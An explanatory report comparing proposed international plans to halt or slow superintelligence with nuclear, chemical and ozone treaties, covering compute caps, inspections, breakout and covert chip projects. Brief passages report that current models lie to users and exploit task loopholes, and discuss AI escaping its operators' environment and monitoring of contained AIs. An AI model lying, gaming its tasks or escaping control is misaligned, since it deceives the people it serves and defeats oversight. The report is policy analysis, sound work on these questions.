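# International coordination assumed in plans for surviving advanced AI, compared with nuclear, chemical and ozone agreements

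## What the plans ask of governments, and how precedent can test it

Superintelligence (ASI) is artificial intelligence much better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but several companies say they are trying to, and some of their leaders have warned that it could cause human extinction. In response, researchers and campaigners have written success plans, which are step-by-step accounts of how the world gets through the arrival of very advanced AI without catastrophe. Most of these plans depend on governments reaching agreements, above all those of the United States and China. One way to judge how much the plans demand is to compare them with the record of earlier agreements on nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and the ozone layer.

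Four plans would have governments do different things. Under *A Narrow Path*, from the campaign group ControlAI, countries would block the development of superintelligence for 20 years and build international institutions to keep that block from collapsing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, sets out a draft agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of AI training runs and restrict research, potentially for decades. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, the two countries agree on a monitored slowdown that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would rely mainly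 on threats, with states deterring a rival's bid for superintelligence by standing ready to sabotage it.

Negotiators in Plan A have about a year to reach a deal, far less time than START I took. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, described the plan on Lawfare's podcast in August 2026. In the scenario, the US government chooses its course in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2030 if there is no deal. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated START I on and off for nine years. The treaty, which limited each side to 6,000 deployed long-range nuclear warheads, was signed in 1991 and took effect in 1994.

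Those dates come from the notes to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which is on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and is closely related to MIRI's agreement. The draft would give governments 120 days from the day the treaty takes effect to find every sizeable cluster of AI chips on their territory and move it into declared facilities. This deadline is not comparable to START's nine years of talks, because the 120 days begin long after talks have ended.

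### Writing a plan as dated steps

Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Plan A's recommendation of "an international deal between all major world powers". The phrase is easy to agree with, but it leaves open who proposes the deal, who can refuse it, how anyone would check compliance, and what a government does in the second year, when it sees an advantage in cheating.

The AI Futures Project tests policies with a method it calls scenario scrutiny. The proposer tries to write a plausible, step-by-step story in which the policy makes the world better, and looks for the point where the story stops working. The group's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* gives an example from its own drafting. The writers wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before either had an AI that outperformed the best human programmers. When they gave the pause a date, they saw that a robust agreement would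 need verification technology, much of which did not exist. They added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, and the discovery changed which policies they now put first. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an account by the blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed to the plan's text, the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to get ready. For a deal in 2029, someone must therefore be funding that work by 2027 or 2028, before most governments would have accepted that they need a deal.

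The method also identifies where a plan assumes good behavior without giving actors a reason for it. The AI Futures Project suggests asking at each step whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning whether every actor has already done what best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. Countries that would race without an agreement will probably look for ways out after signing one, so planners have to explain what would stop them. Plan A deliberately applies this test unevenly. Alexander explains that the plan stipulates that the American government makes only good choices, while every other country follows its own incentives.

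Dated steps are also easier for outsiders to criticize. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* grants that Plan A goes into detail on making all compute visible to governments and letting each side disable the other's, but objects that the deal has no procedures for making decisions. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he possibly regrets having nothing important happen in the timeline before the deal with China. He now thinks that serious domestic regulation would more realistically come first and make the deal more likely. The 120-day deadline is also somewhat open to criticism. The book's draft creates a new international agency to oversee the moving of chips, and its notes point out that the nuclear treaties had an easier start because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was more than a decade old when the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it work. Unless governments recruit and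 train the AI inspectors in advance, the new agency would still be hiring when the 120 days ran out.

Proponents of scenario scrutiny list several drawbacks. A story follows a single path and does not mark which of its details are guesses, and writers may grow confident in a future merely because they have described it at length. Scenario planning, an older practice, considers several futures instead. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office, GO-Science, combines six uncertainties into five contrasting futures and leaves government policy out of all of them, so that officials can try their own policies against each one. A reader of the AI Futures Project's post also objected that real leaders act on pride and whim as well as interest, so a scenario in perfect equilibrium may still misjudge them. This seems right. Scenario scrutiny can show whether the steps of a plan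 fit together, but writers still have to rely on their own judgement for how governments would behave. The history of past treaties can help test that judgement, because it shows what governments did.

### Why the plans centre on compute

An agreement has to cover something inspectors can find and count. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft agreement concedes that software is considerably harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, so the plans focus on compute, the chips and processing used to train and run AI systems. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, and very few companies can supply them. NVIDIA designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and TSMC's most advanced machines come from a single Dutch firm, ASML. The largest data centres are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a power station produces. According to Astral Codex Ten, the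 AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips through customer records and the visibility of the big sites. That figure is the project's projection for its own plan, and no pair of rival governments has yet tried such a search.

A compute threshold is a number of chips in one place, or a number of FLOP, above which an agreement forbids or monitors activity. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. MIRI's draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires any cluster more powerful than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips to be in a monitored facility.

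The limit on chips makes the limit on training enforceable, because nobody can quickly exceed the training limit without first exceeding the chip limit. The book's draft rates an H100 at 990 trillion operations a second, so 16 of them perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. Running continuously, they would need about 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or two years, to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer who wanted to get there in a month would need nearly 400 chips, far too many to stay outside the monitoring rules.

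Better algorithms weaken this arrangement over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the FLOP needed to reach a given level of ability fall threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, and their draft requires no approval or monitoring below 10²². They would therefore restrict research as well as hardware. Commenters on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A disagreed about how far algorithms could weaken limits on computing. One argued that researchers will probably find an algorithm efficient enough to make limits on giant data centres irrelevant. If so, governments could account for every large data centre and still miss a dangerous project. Another replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress itself depends on large-scale computing, and a third that Plan A includes significant efforts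 to slow such progress.

### From negotiation to entry into force

A treaty passes through several stages, which can take different amounts of time. Governments first negotiate a text. They sign it to show that they accept it, but signing does not normally oblige them to carry it out. They consent to be bound by ratifying the treaty, which often depends on domestic politics. A US president, for example, can ratify a treaty only after two thirds of the senators present have approved it. The treaty becomes binding on the states that have ratified it, called its parties, when it enters into force. A treaty among many states usually enters into force only after a set number have ratified it, so it can have dozens of signatures without yet binding any state.

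Deadlines for action, such as the 120 days for chip clusters, start from entry into force. A plan that calls for "a treaty by 2029" is therefore ambiguous by several years, because it could mean a treaty that is signed, in force or carried out by then. For a plan that has to stay ahead of a technology, the date when the parties carry out the treaty matters most, since signing it does not shut down any chips.

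Governments can go faster by making a political commitment that needs no ratification, but a later government can drop it more easily. MIRI expects something like this at the start, with joint declarations, channels between officials and advance notice of large training runs. Binding limits would follow.

### Five measures

Five measures make it possible to hold a plan for AI and a past treaty to the same standard.

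| Measure | Definition | Question for any plan |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The time from the start of negotiations to entry into force, and from there to full compliance | By what date must the agreement bind, and how long have comparable agreements taken? |
| Participation | How many of the states that matter to the problem become parties | Which states have to join, and what happens if one of them refuses? |
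| Depth | How far the agreement makes states depart from what they would have done without it | What would each government have to give up that it wants to keep? |
| Verification | The methods by which parties check that others comply | Would the others detect a violation early enough to respond? |
| Duration | How long the agreement keeps its parties bound and compliant | For how many years must it hold, and what could end it sooner? |

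Depth is the easiest of these to overlook. Nearly every country may join a treaty because it requires no sacrifice from most of them, and its wide membership is then weak evidence about an agreement that would require large sacrifices. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their agreement the world would forgo some beneficial uses of AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, inspections might expose secrets, and industry and financial markets would bear losses.

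A plan's demands on one measure often depend on its demands on another. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that a pause by the United States and China without global enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up. These are rough estimates from 2025, but they show why a halt of decades has to include almost everyone, while a shorter slowdown could begin with two countries. Wide participation also slows decisions, because more governments have to approve each change. For this reason, MIRI's agreement starts with a governing council of two, the United States and China. The draft on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* site has a council of 15.

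Good inspections make it harder to run a covert project, meaning AI development hidden from the other parties to an agreement. They can also reveal breakout, in which a party leaves or breaks the agreement and rushes to develop the forbidden capability, but inspectors may be unable to stop it. Guarding against breakout therefore depends on the agreement lasting. *five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, by one of Plan A's writers, rates the breakdown of the deal as a bigger and more neglected risk than covert projects. If that is right, a record of treaties that parties could verify but that did not last would offer little reassurance.

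### What precedent can and cannot show

A precedent shows that states have done something at least once, and under what conditions. MIRI uses precedents this way, article by article. It draws on START I for its rules on gathering chips into monitored sites, on the Chemical Weapons Convention for short-notice inspections, and on the IAEA's use of cameras and sensors for continuous monitoring of facilities. Each precedent is fair evidence that governments can accept that kind of obligation. But no earlier treaty combined these obligations, so there is no precedent for the whole plan, and Scher and colleagues write that their proposal "requires unprecedented international cooperation".

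The conditions under which states acted in the past matter as much as what they did. The AI Futures Project wants scenario scrutiny to expose bad analogies, among other weaknesses. Its example is the idea that retraining programmes will help workers through the arrival of human-level AI because they helped in earlier waves of automation, although this time the machines could also do the jobs for which people retrain. The argument that states can control AI because they controlled nuclear weapons can be checked in the same way, by asking how many states had to agree, what they gave up, how visible the forbidden object was, and whether the plan assumes the same circumstances will hold again.

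A lack of precedent does not show that a step is impossible. Every type of agreement had a first instance, and an observer who relied on precedent alone would have ruled it out the year before. MIRI makes a similar point about political will, which in its view is often missing until it suddenly appears, perhaps after a crisis or a near miss. That is true, but it does little to support any particular plan, because supporters of a hopeless plan could say the same. Proponents of an unprecedented step still have to explain what would bring governments to do now what they have never done. When a plan needs several such steps within a few years of one another, its proponents have to explain how all of them would happen together.

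## Plans that ban superintelligence by treaty

Supporters of a treaty ban expect governments to act out of self-preservation. They think superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone, including the people of the country that built it, so no state would gain by building it first. Scher and colleagues, who drafted MIRI's agreement, describe the race as a collective action problem. In this account, developers who fear the result continue because they expect others to go ahead without them, and a treaty would let them all stop together.

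### The case for stopping

The argument starts from how developers make AI. An automated training process sets the hundreds of billions of numbers, called weights, that determine a model's behaviour, and nobody can give the model a particular goal by adjusting them by hand. Scher and colleagues point out that current models sometimes lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks, even though their developers try to prevent this. They infer that developers are not on track to learn how to control a far more capable system before they build one.

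Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, because governments already impose strict rules on nuclear power and other industries for risks hundreds of times less likely. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, in which 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. Because respondents were judging something nobody has observed, the survey is better evidence that specialists are worried than that the 10% figure is right.

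The drafters would stop AI development early because nobody can predict how large a training run has to be to produce a dangerous model. Once such a model exists, governments would have to control who runs it as well as who trains the next one, and that would take much more intrusive monitoring. Inspectors would also have more computing hardware to find if governments waited. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) cites forecasts that the computing power available for AI will grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030.

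Scher and colleagues also consider less demanding options. They think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they would not rely on it, because nobody knows how long it will take to learn to control superintelligence. Some companies hope that AI systems will do much of this research, which would shorten the time needed. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be unable to solve the problem quickly, while more capable ones would be riskier to build. They also doubt that defensive technology can provide enough protection, since a new biological weapon, for example, may be much easier to use than to defend against.

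The case for such a treaty depends on what national leaders believe. If both the American and Chinese governments think that superintelligence would kill their own citizens, each prefers to stop as long as the other does, and each mainly needs reassurance that the other has stopped. If one of them thinks it could control its own superintelligence, it has a strong motive to cheat, and the other must be able to catch it in time. The drafters rely on fear of superintelligence to get governments to negotiate, but they write the rules for a world in which some governments think they could control it. They accept that, as of mid-2025, neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

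### From a compute cap to A Narrow Path

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) offers governments a complete treaty text of 14 articles. Parties would prohibit AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10²⁴ FLOP. Above a "Danger Threshold" of 10²¹ FLOP, developers would have to show that they followed safeguards such as outside audits and risk assessments. The treaty would also ban human-level AI and superintelligence, regardless of how much computing produced them.

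Miotti's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP covers the possession and use of AI systems as well as their development. Even in 2023, a government that joined would have had to take GPT-4 away from its users, because the model had taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, by an estimate that MIRI cites. MIRI's later draft keeps the same cap but applies it only to new training, so people could keep using existing models.

The treaty is much less definite about enforcement. Each party would report its own large concentrations of chips and promise to negotiate in good faith about outside inspectors and a new international agency. Each would also rehearse an emergency plan for detecting and stopping a dangerous training run. Miotti names the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the Chemical Weapons Convention as sources of principles. The NPT clearly influenced the article on arms races, which commits parties to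 negotiate in good faith to end them.

Miotti was also the lead author of *A Narrow Path*, a three-phase plan that ControlAI published in October 2024. In Phase 0, Safety, countries immediately adopt new laws and create new institutions at home to block superintelligence for 20 years. In Phase 1, Stability, they set up international institutions to protect the block. In Phase 2, Flourishing, scientists work out how to measure intelligence and how to design AI that is safe from the start, so that people can eventually have very powerful AI under human control.

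Phase 0 has four conditions. No AI may improve other AIs, and none may be able to escape the environment its operators run it in. Developers may not build "unbounded" systems, whose behaviour and limits they cannot predict. Governments must keep the general intelligence of AI systems below a superhuman level. Developers would need a licence for models above a certain size, measured largely by training compute, and cloud companies would have to identify their customers and be able to shut a model down.

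National regulators, independent of politicians, would enforce all this. They could stop a training run, revoke a licence permanently, remove a team or prosecute individuals, and in extreme cases dissolve a company and auction its assets. According to a test of the plan against Chinese politics, it is doubtful that regulators there could be independent enough.

The rule against AIs improving AIs drew the most criticism when ControlAI presented the plan online. Under the rule, a coding assistant could correct typos or write trivial functions, but AI could not play a major role in developing better AI. One critic thought this line was too blurry to enforce and expected companies to test it constantly. A *Narrow Path* co-author replied that the rule covers only "found systems", meaning AI produced by mathematical optimisation, and not ordinary software. The critic pointed out that ChatGPT and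 nearly every other useful AI system is made that way. The critic seems to be right about how disruptive the rule would be. Some large technology companies already said in 2025 that AI wrote a substantial fraction of their code, so they would have to give up an established way of working.

Phase 1 includes GUARD, a joint international project for AI research. One commenter compared it to a Manhattan Project with a ban on competitors, and another suggested that GUARD sell shares and subscriptions to make the industry more willing to accept it. Because shutting down a model would be expensive for the company running it, a third proposed giving the regulator the shutdown switch and letting companies sue if it was used needlessly. A fourth found no source for the introduction's claim that superintelligence might cost only tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. The cost largely determines how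 many countries and companies could try to build superintelligence, and so how many a treaty has to restrain.

### MIRI's limits on training and chips

MIRI's draft agreement has 15 articles. Article I forbids the parties to develop superintelligence or to let anyone under their jurisdiction work towards it. The next articles ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for smaller runs above 10²² FLOP. They also forbid post-training (further training of an existing model) above 10²³ FLOP and set a limit of 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities.

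The ban on training applies well below the amount of compute developers had already used. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. By 2025 about 30 models had passed 10²⁵. The drafters chose a low limit because they think setting it too high is much worse than setting it too low, and they would let negotiators change it. Without the separate limit on post-training, a developer could keep improving a large model that predates the agreement.

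Anyone planning a training run above 10²² FLOP would first report its code, data and expected size to a new Coalition Technical Body. The body's staff could examine the data under supervision at the developer's secure site. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run, and the body could pause it later if the results looked alarming. The body could also authorise specialised runs, such as medical ones.

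The limit of 16 chips is low. In 2025 a cluster of that size cost about $500,000 and was roughly what a well-funded university laboratory owned. Governments would have to move anything larger into facilities few enough to monitor, and would need approval to sell or transfer advanced chips. Chip factories would have to accept monitoring or close. A facility would have to shut down if inspectors could not establish what its chips were doing. Inspectors would at first need physical access to the chips, though tamper-resistant devices in the chips might later replace some visits.

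The chip limit supports the ban on training much better than it supports the lower thresholds. The 16 H100s that would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP could reach 10²² in about a week and 10²³ in about ten weeks. A laboratory could therefore use unmonitored chips for a run it is required to report, or for an illegal amount of post-training. For these smaller runs, the parties would have to rely more on honest reporting, whistleblowers and intelligence.

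Scher and colleagues considered going further and destroying every AI chip and chip factory. They estimate that a country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others plenty of time to intervene. Their draft keeps the chips so that people can go on using existing AI. This shortens the breakout time, because a government that seized its own monitored data centres would already have the hardware.

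### Limits on research

Article VIII restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. It covers more efficient AI chips, new ways of making them, and methods that would greatly reduce the computing needed to train a general-purpose model. It also covers distributed training, in which developers spread one training run over many sites. MIRI examined the danger of distributed training again in a May 2026 technical report, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* Some of the restricted research would be allowed under review, and the rest would be banned. Narrow uses such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars would stay legal.

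Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but give three reasons for making an exception. First, if algorithms keep improving at the usual rate, home computers would eventually be powerful enough for dangerous AI. They think monitoring these computers would be wrong, even if it were possible. Second, progress can come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress. Third, a completely different approach to AI might need so much less computing than the current one that limits on chips would not stop it.

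Enforcement would focus on the people with the skills for this work. The drafters believe there are only thousands or tens of thousands of them, few enough for governments to interview many of them and to protect those who report violations. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm would suggest that someone had done forbidden research. *Article IX* of the related draft on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* goes further and would place permanent auditors in some high-risk organisations, including former AI laboratories. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the proposal, Scher (2025) acknowledged that harmless and dangerous AI work can be hard to tell apart.

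### Inspection, disputes and the use of force

The agreement's two-member governing body, the Executive Council, would decide by consensus. The head of the Coalition Technical Body could tighten a threshold in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Any party could request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspicious site. A party accused of a violation would have five days to respond.

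The council approves challenge inspections and rules on violations, but it acts only by consensus. On a plain reading, either founder could block an inspection of its own facilities or a finding against itself. The draft partly compensates for this weakness by committing both countries to check on each other with their own intelligence services. The agreement between these two states, the ones that matter most, would therefore depend more on what each could find out for itself than on the new international body.

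Article XII lets the parties restrict trade, freeze assets, ban visas or appeal to the UN Security Council when they have credible evidence that a state or a private group is trying to build superintelligence. If these measures fail, or in an emergency, they may carry out narrow cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved. An attacker would have to explain its reasons publicly, limit the harm to others, and stop once the dangerous work had stopped. The council would then review whether the attack was necessary and proportionate.

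MIRI argues that states would attack such facilities anyway if they understood the threat, and that the agreement makes this less likely by giving them other options first. This is plausible when the facility belongs to a small country or a company, but much less so when it belongs to a state with nuclear weapons, which might retaliate against even a narrow strike.

### Which treaties the drafters copied

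MIRI pairs most articles of its proposed treaty with precedents in earlier law. Besides the treaties already mentioned, it draws on the 1987 INF Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles.

| Article | Subject | Models cited |
|---|---|---|
| I | Basic prohibition | NPT, Article I |
| V | Moving chips to monitored sites | START I |
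| VI | Monitoring chip production and sales | IAEA monitoring of reactors; INF Treaty inspections |
| VII | Checking how chips are used | Sharing of missile-test data under START I; IAEA cameras and sensors |
| VIII | Limits on research | US Atomic Energy Act of 1946; US export controls |
| IX | Checking the limits on research | Atomic Energy Act; International Science and Technology Center |
| X | Challenge inspections and shared information | Chemical Weapons Convention; IAEA |
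| XI | Disputes | Chemical Weapons Convention |
| XII | Action against violators | UN Charter, Chapter VII |
| XIV | Amendments and three-yearly reviews | NPT; Chemical Weapons Convention |

The precedents for chip controls and inspections are the closest, because they come from agreements in which states accepted similar duties towards one another. The precedents for restricting research are weaker. The Atomic Energy Act made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, but it was an American law that protected an American lead. It did not commit the United States to stop its own research in exchange for a rival doing the same. The International Science and Technology Center gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work, which could be useful for AI researchers too, but it helped scientists leave weapons research without banning that research.

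Article XII of MIRI's draft also goes further than its model, Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Chapter VII lets the Security Council authorise force, subject to a veto by any of its five permanent members, and separately recognises a right of self-defence against armed attack. Article XII would let parties attack a computing project and have the attack reviewed afterwards.

The international body also has good models. The notes to Article III of the book's draft cite the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects sites and oversees the destruction of stockpiles.

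### The staged route

MIRI describes a gradual route to these measures because it does not expect governments to adopt them all at once. The United States and China would begin by jointly promising not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Each would start tracking AI chips and research at home, share limited information, and fund early work on verification. They would then add the channels between officials, the advance notice of large training runs, and regular disclosures of what each country's most important AI systems could do.

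They would wait until then to negotiate limits and jointly test ways of checking them. A binding agreement would follow, other countries would join, and its members would try to persuade any holdouts. Scher and colleagues say that arms control has developed in stages like these, and that governments can begin the early ones now, although "there is not yet political will to implement this agreement".

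The early stages require little of governments, however, so success with them would be weak evidence that the later ones will follow. A government can announce its training runs without slowing its AI development. It gives up much more when it agrees to cap them, and the route relies on leaders becoming much more worried by then. ControlAI's later Direct Institutional Plan tries to make them more worried by persuading legislators and officials directly.

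The other difficulty is timing. Writing in late 2025, Scher and colleagues thought their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it then, but they warned that new methods and the spread of chips could weaken it later. MIRI gives no dates for the stages, so it is unclear whether the last one would arrive before the limits stopped working. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* also considers a "Last-minute Wake-up" plan, in which governments respond to an acute emergency first and build global monitoring afterwards. That plan doesn't depend on years of trust-building, but its success also depends on how soon governments act.

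### If a major state refuses

The three proposals start with different countries and would respond differently to a refusal.

| | Miotti's treaty | *A Narrow Path* | MIRI's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to act first | Any two states that ratify | Each government at home | The United States and China |
| By when | In force 60 days after the second ratification | Phase 0 immediately | No calendar date |
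| How long it lasts | Until an agency has compelling evidence that superintelligence can be built safely | At least 20 years | Until the danger has passed, possibly decades |
| If a major state refuses | The treaty still binds the others | Its developers remain outside the national bans | Pressure, then possibly sabotage or force |

Miotti's rule would allow the treaty to take effect very quickly, but two countries with no AI industry could bring it into force. The United States and China would not have to ratify it first, so its entry into force would be little evidence that anyone had stopped building superintelligence. A party could also leave with six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests.

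Countries can begin *A Narrow Path* without waiting for one another, which makes the first step easier. But Phase 0 is supposed to stop developers everywhere, and one country's laws do not bind developers in another. If either the United States or China declined to adopt the bans, the 20-year halt would depend on other countries' ability to restrain that country. The plan deals with defection by states mainly in Phase 1, after governments have accepted the burdens of Phase 0.

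MIRI's proposed agreement cannot start without both leading powers. If both join, Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other countries to follow, attracted by security and access to permitted AI, or pushed by sanctions. They aim for at least as much adherence as the NPT has. They also recognise that reluctance can spread, because companies in a country about to join will worry about competitors in one that is not. The agreement would therefore apply export controls on chips and chip-making equipment to countries that stay out, from the start.

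A founder that later decided to withdraw would be harder to deal with. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must cooperate while the others make sure that it cannot go on to build superintelligence. A small country might have no choice but to comply. But if the United States or China decided to leave, it would probably be because it wanted the capability it was supposed to help dismantle, and only the other founder would be strong enough to make it comply.

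## Plan A: a monitored slowdown agreed by the United States and China

The AI Futures Project expects any deal between the United States and China to break down eventually. It therefore designed Plan A so that each government could destroy the other's data centres at any point in the slowdown if the other cheated or left the deal.

Plan A is a recommendation, not a forecast. In its announcement, the AI Futures Project calls it "the least bad plan we currently know of". Six authors wrote it as a year-by-year story that runs to 2040, with more than a dozen supplements on subjects such as verification and covert projects. They also discuss alternatives, including Plan S, a much longer halt.

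### From alarm to a pause

In the story, a series of new AI systems alarms the US government in the late 2020s. The government concludes that it cannot control events while companies and countries are racing, but its analysts warn that China would gain a dangerous advantage if the United States slowed down alone. According to Astral Codex Ten, the president therefore proposes that the two countries regulate AI together, and China agrees.

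The Japanese technology site ITmedia gives a timeline of the plan in *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*. In 2029 the United States and China agree to stop training new models, though people can keep using existing ones. By 2030 most countries have joined a Consortium that manages AI development.

Each government declares its AI chips, and the two then take joint control of the supply of new ones. They order designers such as NVIDIA and Huawei, and manufacturers such as TSMC, Intel and China's SMIC, to sell only to licensed customers, and both send auditors to the factories. Astral Codex Ten presents this step as easy because all these companies are in the United States, China or countries that depend on them. Friedman disagrees in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, because Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have their own interests and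 Friedman expects them to bargain for security guarantees and access to technology.

The two governments also move existing chips into licensed data centres, which the plan calls "whitesites". Each country's auditors inspect the other's sites, install monitoring equipment and check it for tampering. Friedman reports that the project's own assessment lists work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring as not started or behind schedule, while the scenario allows roughly three years to get from prototypes to worldwide enforcement.

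Monitoring would affect ordinary users as well as AI companies. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that governments would have physical access to the readable text passing through data centres, at a time when most of the economy runs on AI. The plan lets some customers use AI without the provider keeping their data, but guarantees this only for computing equal to 100,000 H100 chips worldwide, out of a total that eventually exceeds 100 billion. One of the plan's writers replied that the plan would still work if a much larger share had this protection.

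### The chips that nobody finds

The safety of the deal depends on how many chips escape the search. Astral Codex Ten gives the project's 98.5% estimate both as a share of all the world's existing chips and as the minimum share of China's chips that the United States can be confident are in monitored sites. These claims are very different because China owns a small part of the world's supply, 8% before the deal according to Forethought's critique of the plan, *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. If China hid 1.5% of the world's chips, it would be hiding nearly a fifth of its own.

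The project's supplement on covert projects uses the worldwide measure. It estimates that a competent Chinese effort that started diverting chips a year before the deal could probably hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The figure of 98.5% is therefore close to the pessimistic end of a forecast, which also assumes that the United States does its part of the search competently.

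A government would gain little by training AI on ordinary devices instead of hidden AI chips. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites Plan A's estimate that training one leading model would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers. The largest training run so far on scattered machines reached about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model, and it used specialised AI chips.

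The main danger from hidden chips is a secret intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation quickly builds a better one. The AI Futures Project calculates that a covert project with 1.5% of the chips would need more than a decade to reach this point and gain a decisive advantage, because AI research depends heavily on compute. Forethought reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. By that estimate, a project with a hundredth of its rivals' compute would need about 25 years to do what they do in one.

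The covert project would also fall further behind each year, because auditors in the chip factories would keep it from getting new chips. Under the plan, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, so a hidden stock equal to 1.5% of the total in 2030 would be about 0.015% in 2033.

The estimate of a decade depends on how many chips a country hides. In one branch of the scenario, a covert Chinese project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, or 0.25% of the world's total of about 200 million. A project with 1.5% would have six times as many chips and would presumably finish sooner. It could also use any new algorithm that companies published.

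### Public research and a rising ceiling

Once the monitoring works, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek resume training models. They must publish their algorithms, under a rule the plan calls total research transparency, but they keep the weights of their most advanced models secret so that terrorists and covert projects cannot copy them. They must also stay below a shared ceiling on how capable a model may be. The United States and China raise this ceiling together, and people everywhere can use the resulting AIs.

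Publication lets regulators and outside researchers see dangerous methods early. It should also give companies less reason to search for new algorithms, since competitors would get them too. This effect may be weak, because the company that discovers a method can still use it first. According to a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the plan, has accepted that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation.

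Another commenter invented a story to show why regulators might fail. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a technique that makes its model slightly more capable. An American agency with 200 staff hears about it, but is also dealing with complaints about biased models and a data centre that is harming fish. By the time the agency has talked to the Indian regulator, companies in Europe and the United States have copied the technique. The commenter thought that such a system could slow algorithmic progress by at most half, and preferred to control chips and factories because they are physical objects. Plan A is also presented through an invented story, so the commenter was applying the project's own method to a step that the plan treats as manageable.

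The ceiling on AI capability rises until about 2035, when AIs match the best human experts, and then stays there until 2039. By this stage, ITmedia reports, AIs do about 85% of the work in the economy, which grows by around 100% a year. The US government pays each citizen a dividend on the order of a million dollars a year. Other countries receive data centres, access to AI and a share of the new wealth, which gives them a reason to follow the rules.

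While the ceiling holds, these AIs work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. Researchers do not have to trust the AIs completely, because they keep the models in guarded data centres with outside connections so slow that copying a model over them would take decades, and AIs from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behaviour. Astral Codex Ten concedes that these precautions would not contain a superintelligence.

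Around 2040, if researchers are very confident that the AIs are trustworthy, governments give them the final say over dangerous powers such as nuclear weapons. Superintelligence follows soon after, although Alexander says this timing is for the sake of the story. He thinks people should wait until 2100 if the AIs advise it.

The planners do not want to wait that long before the handover, because the deal might collapse, a covert project might catch up, or better chips and algorithms might let a university laboratory build dangerous models. Plan A restricts some research, as MIRI's agreement does, but it relies mainly on solving alignment before that happens.

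### Why China might agree, and how likely the plan is

The scenario assumes that the United States makes good choices, so the harder task is to explain why China would join. Astral Codex Ten gives two reasons. Chinese leaders would share many American worries about the speed of AI, its effects on society and the possibility of extinction. They would also be losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve their position.

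*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* questions whether China will see itself as losing. It estimates that the United States leads in AI models by about eight months, but says it is unclear whether the lead will grow or prove decisive. China already produces more electricity, batteries and industrial robots than the United States. Its leaders may therefore see too little risk of defeat to accept one of the most intrusive agreements in history.

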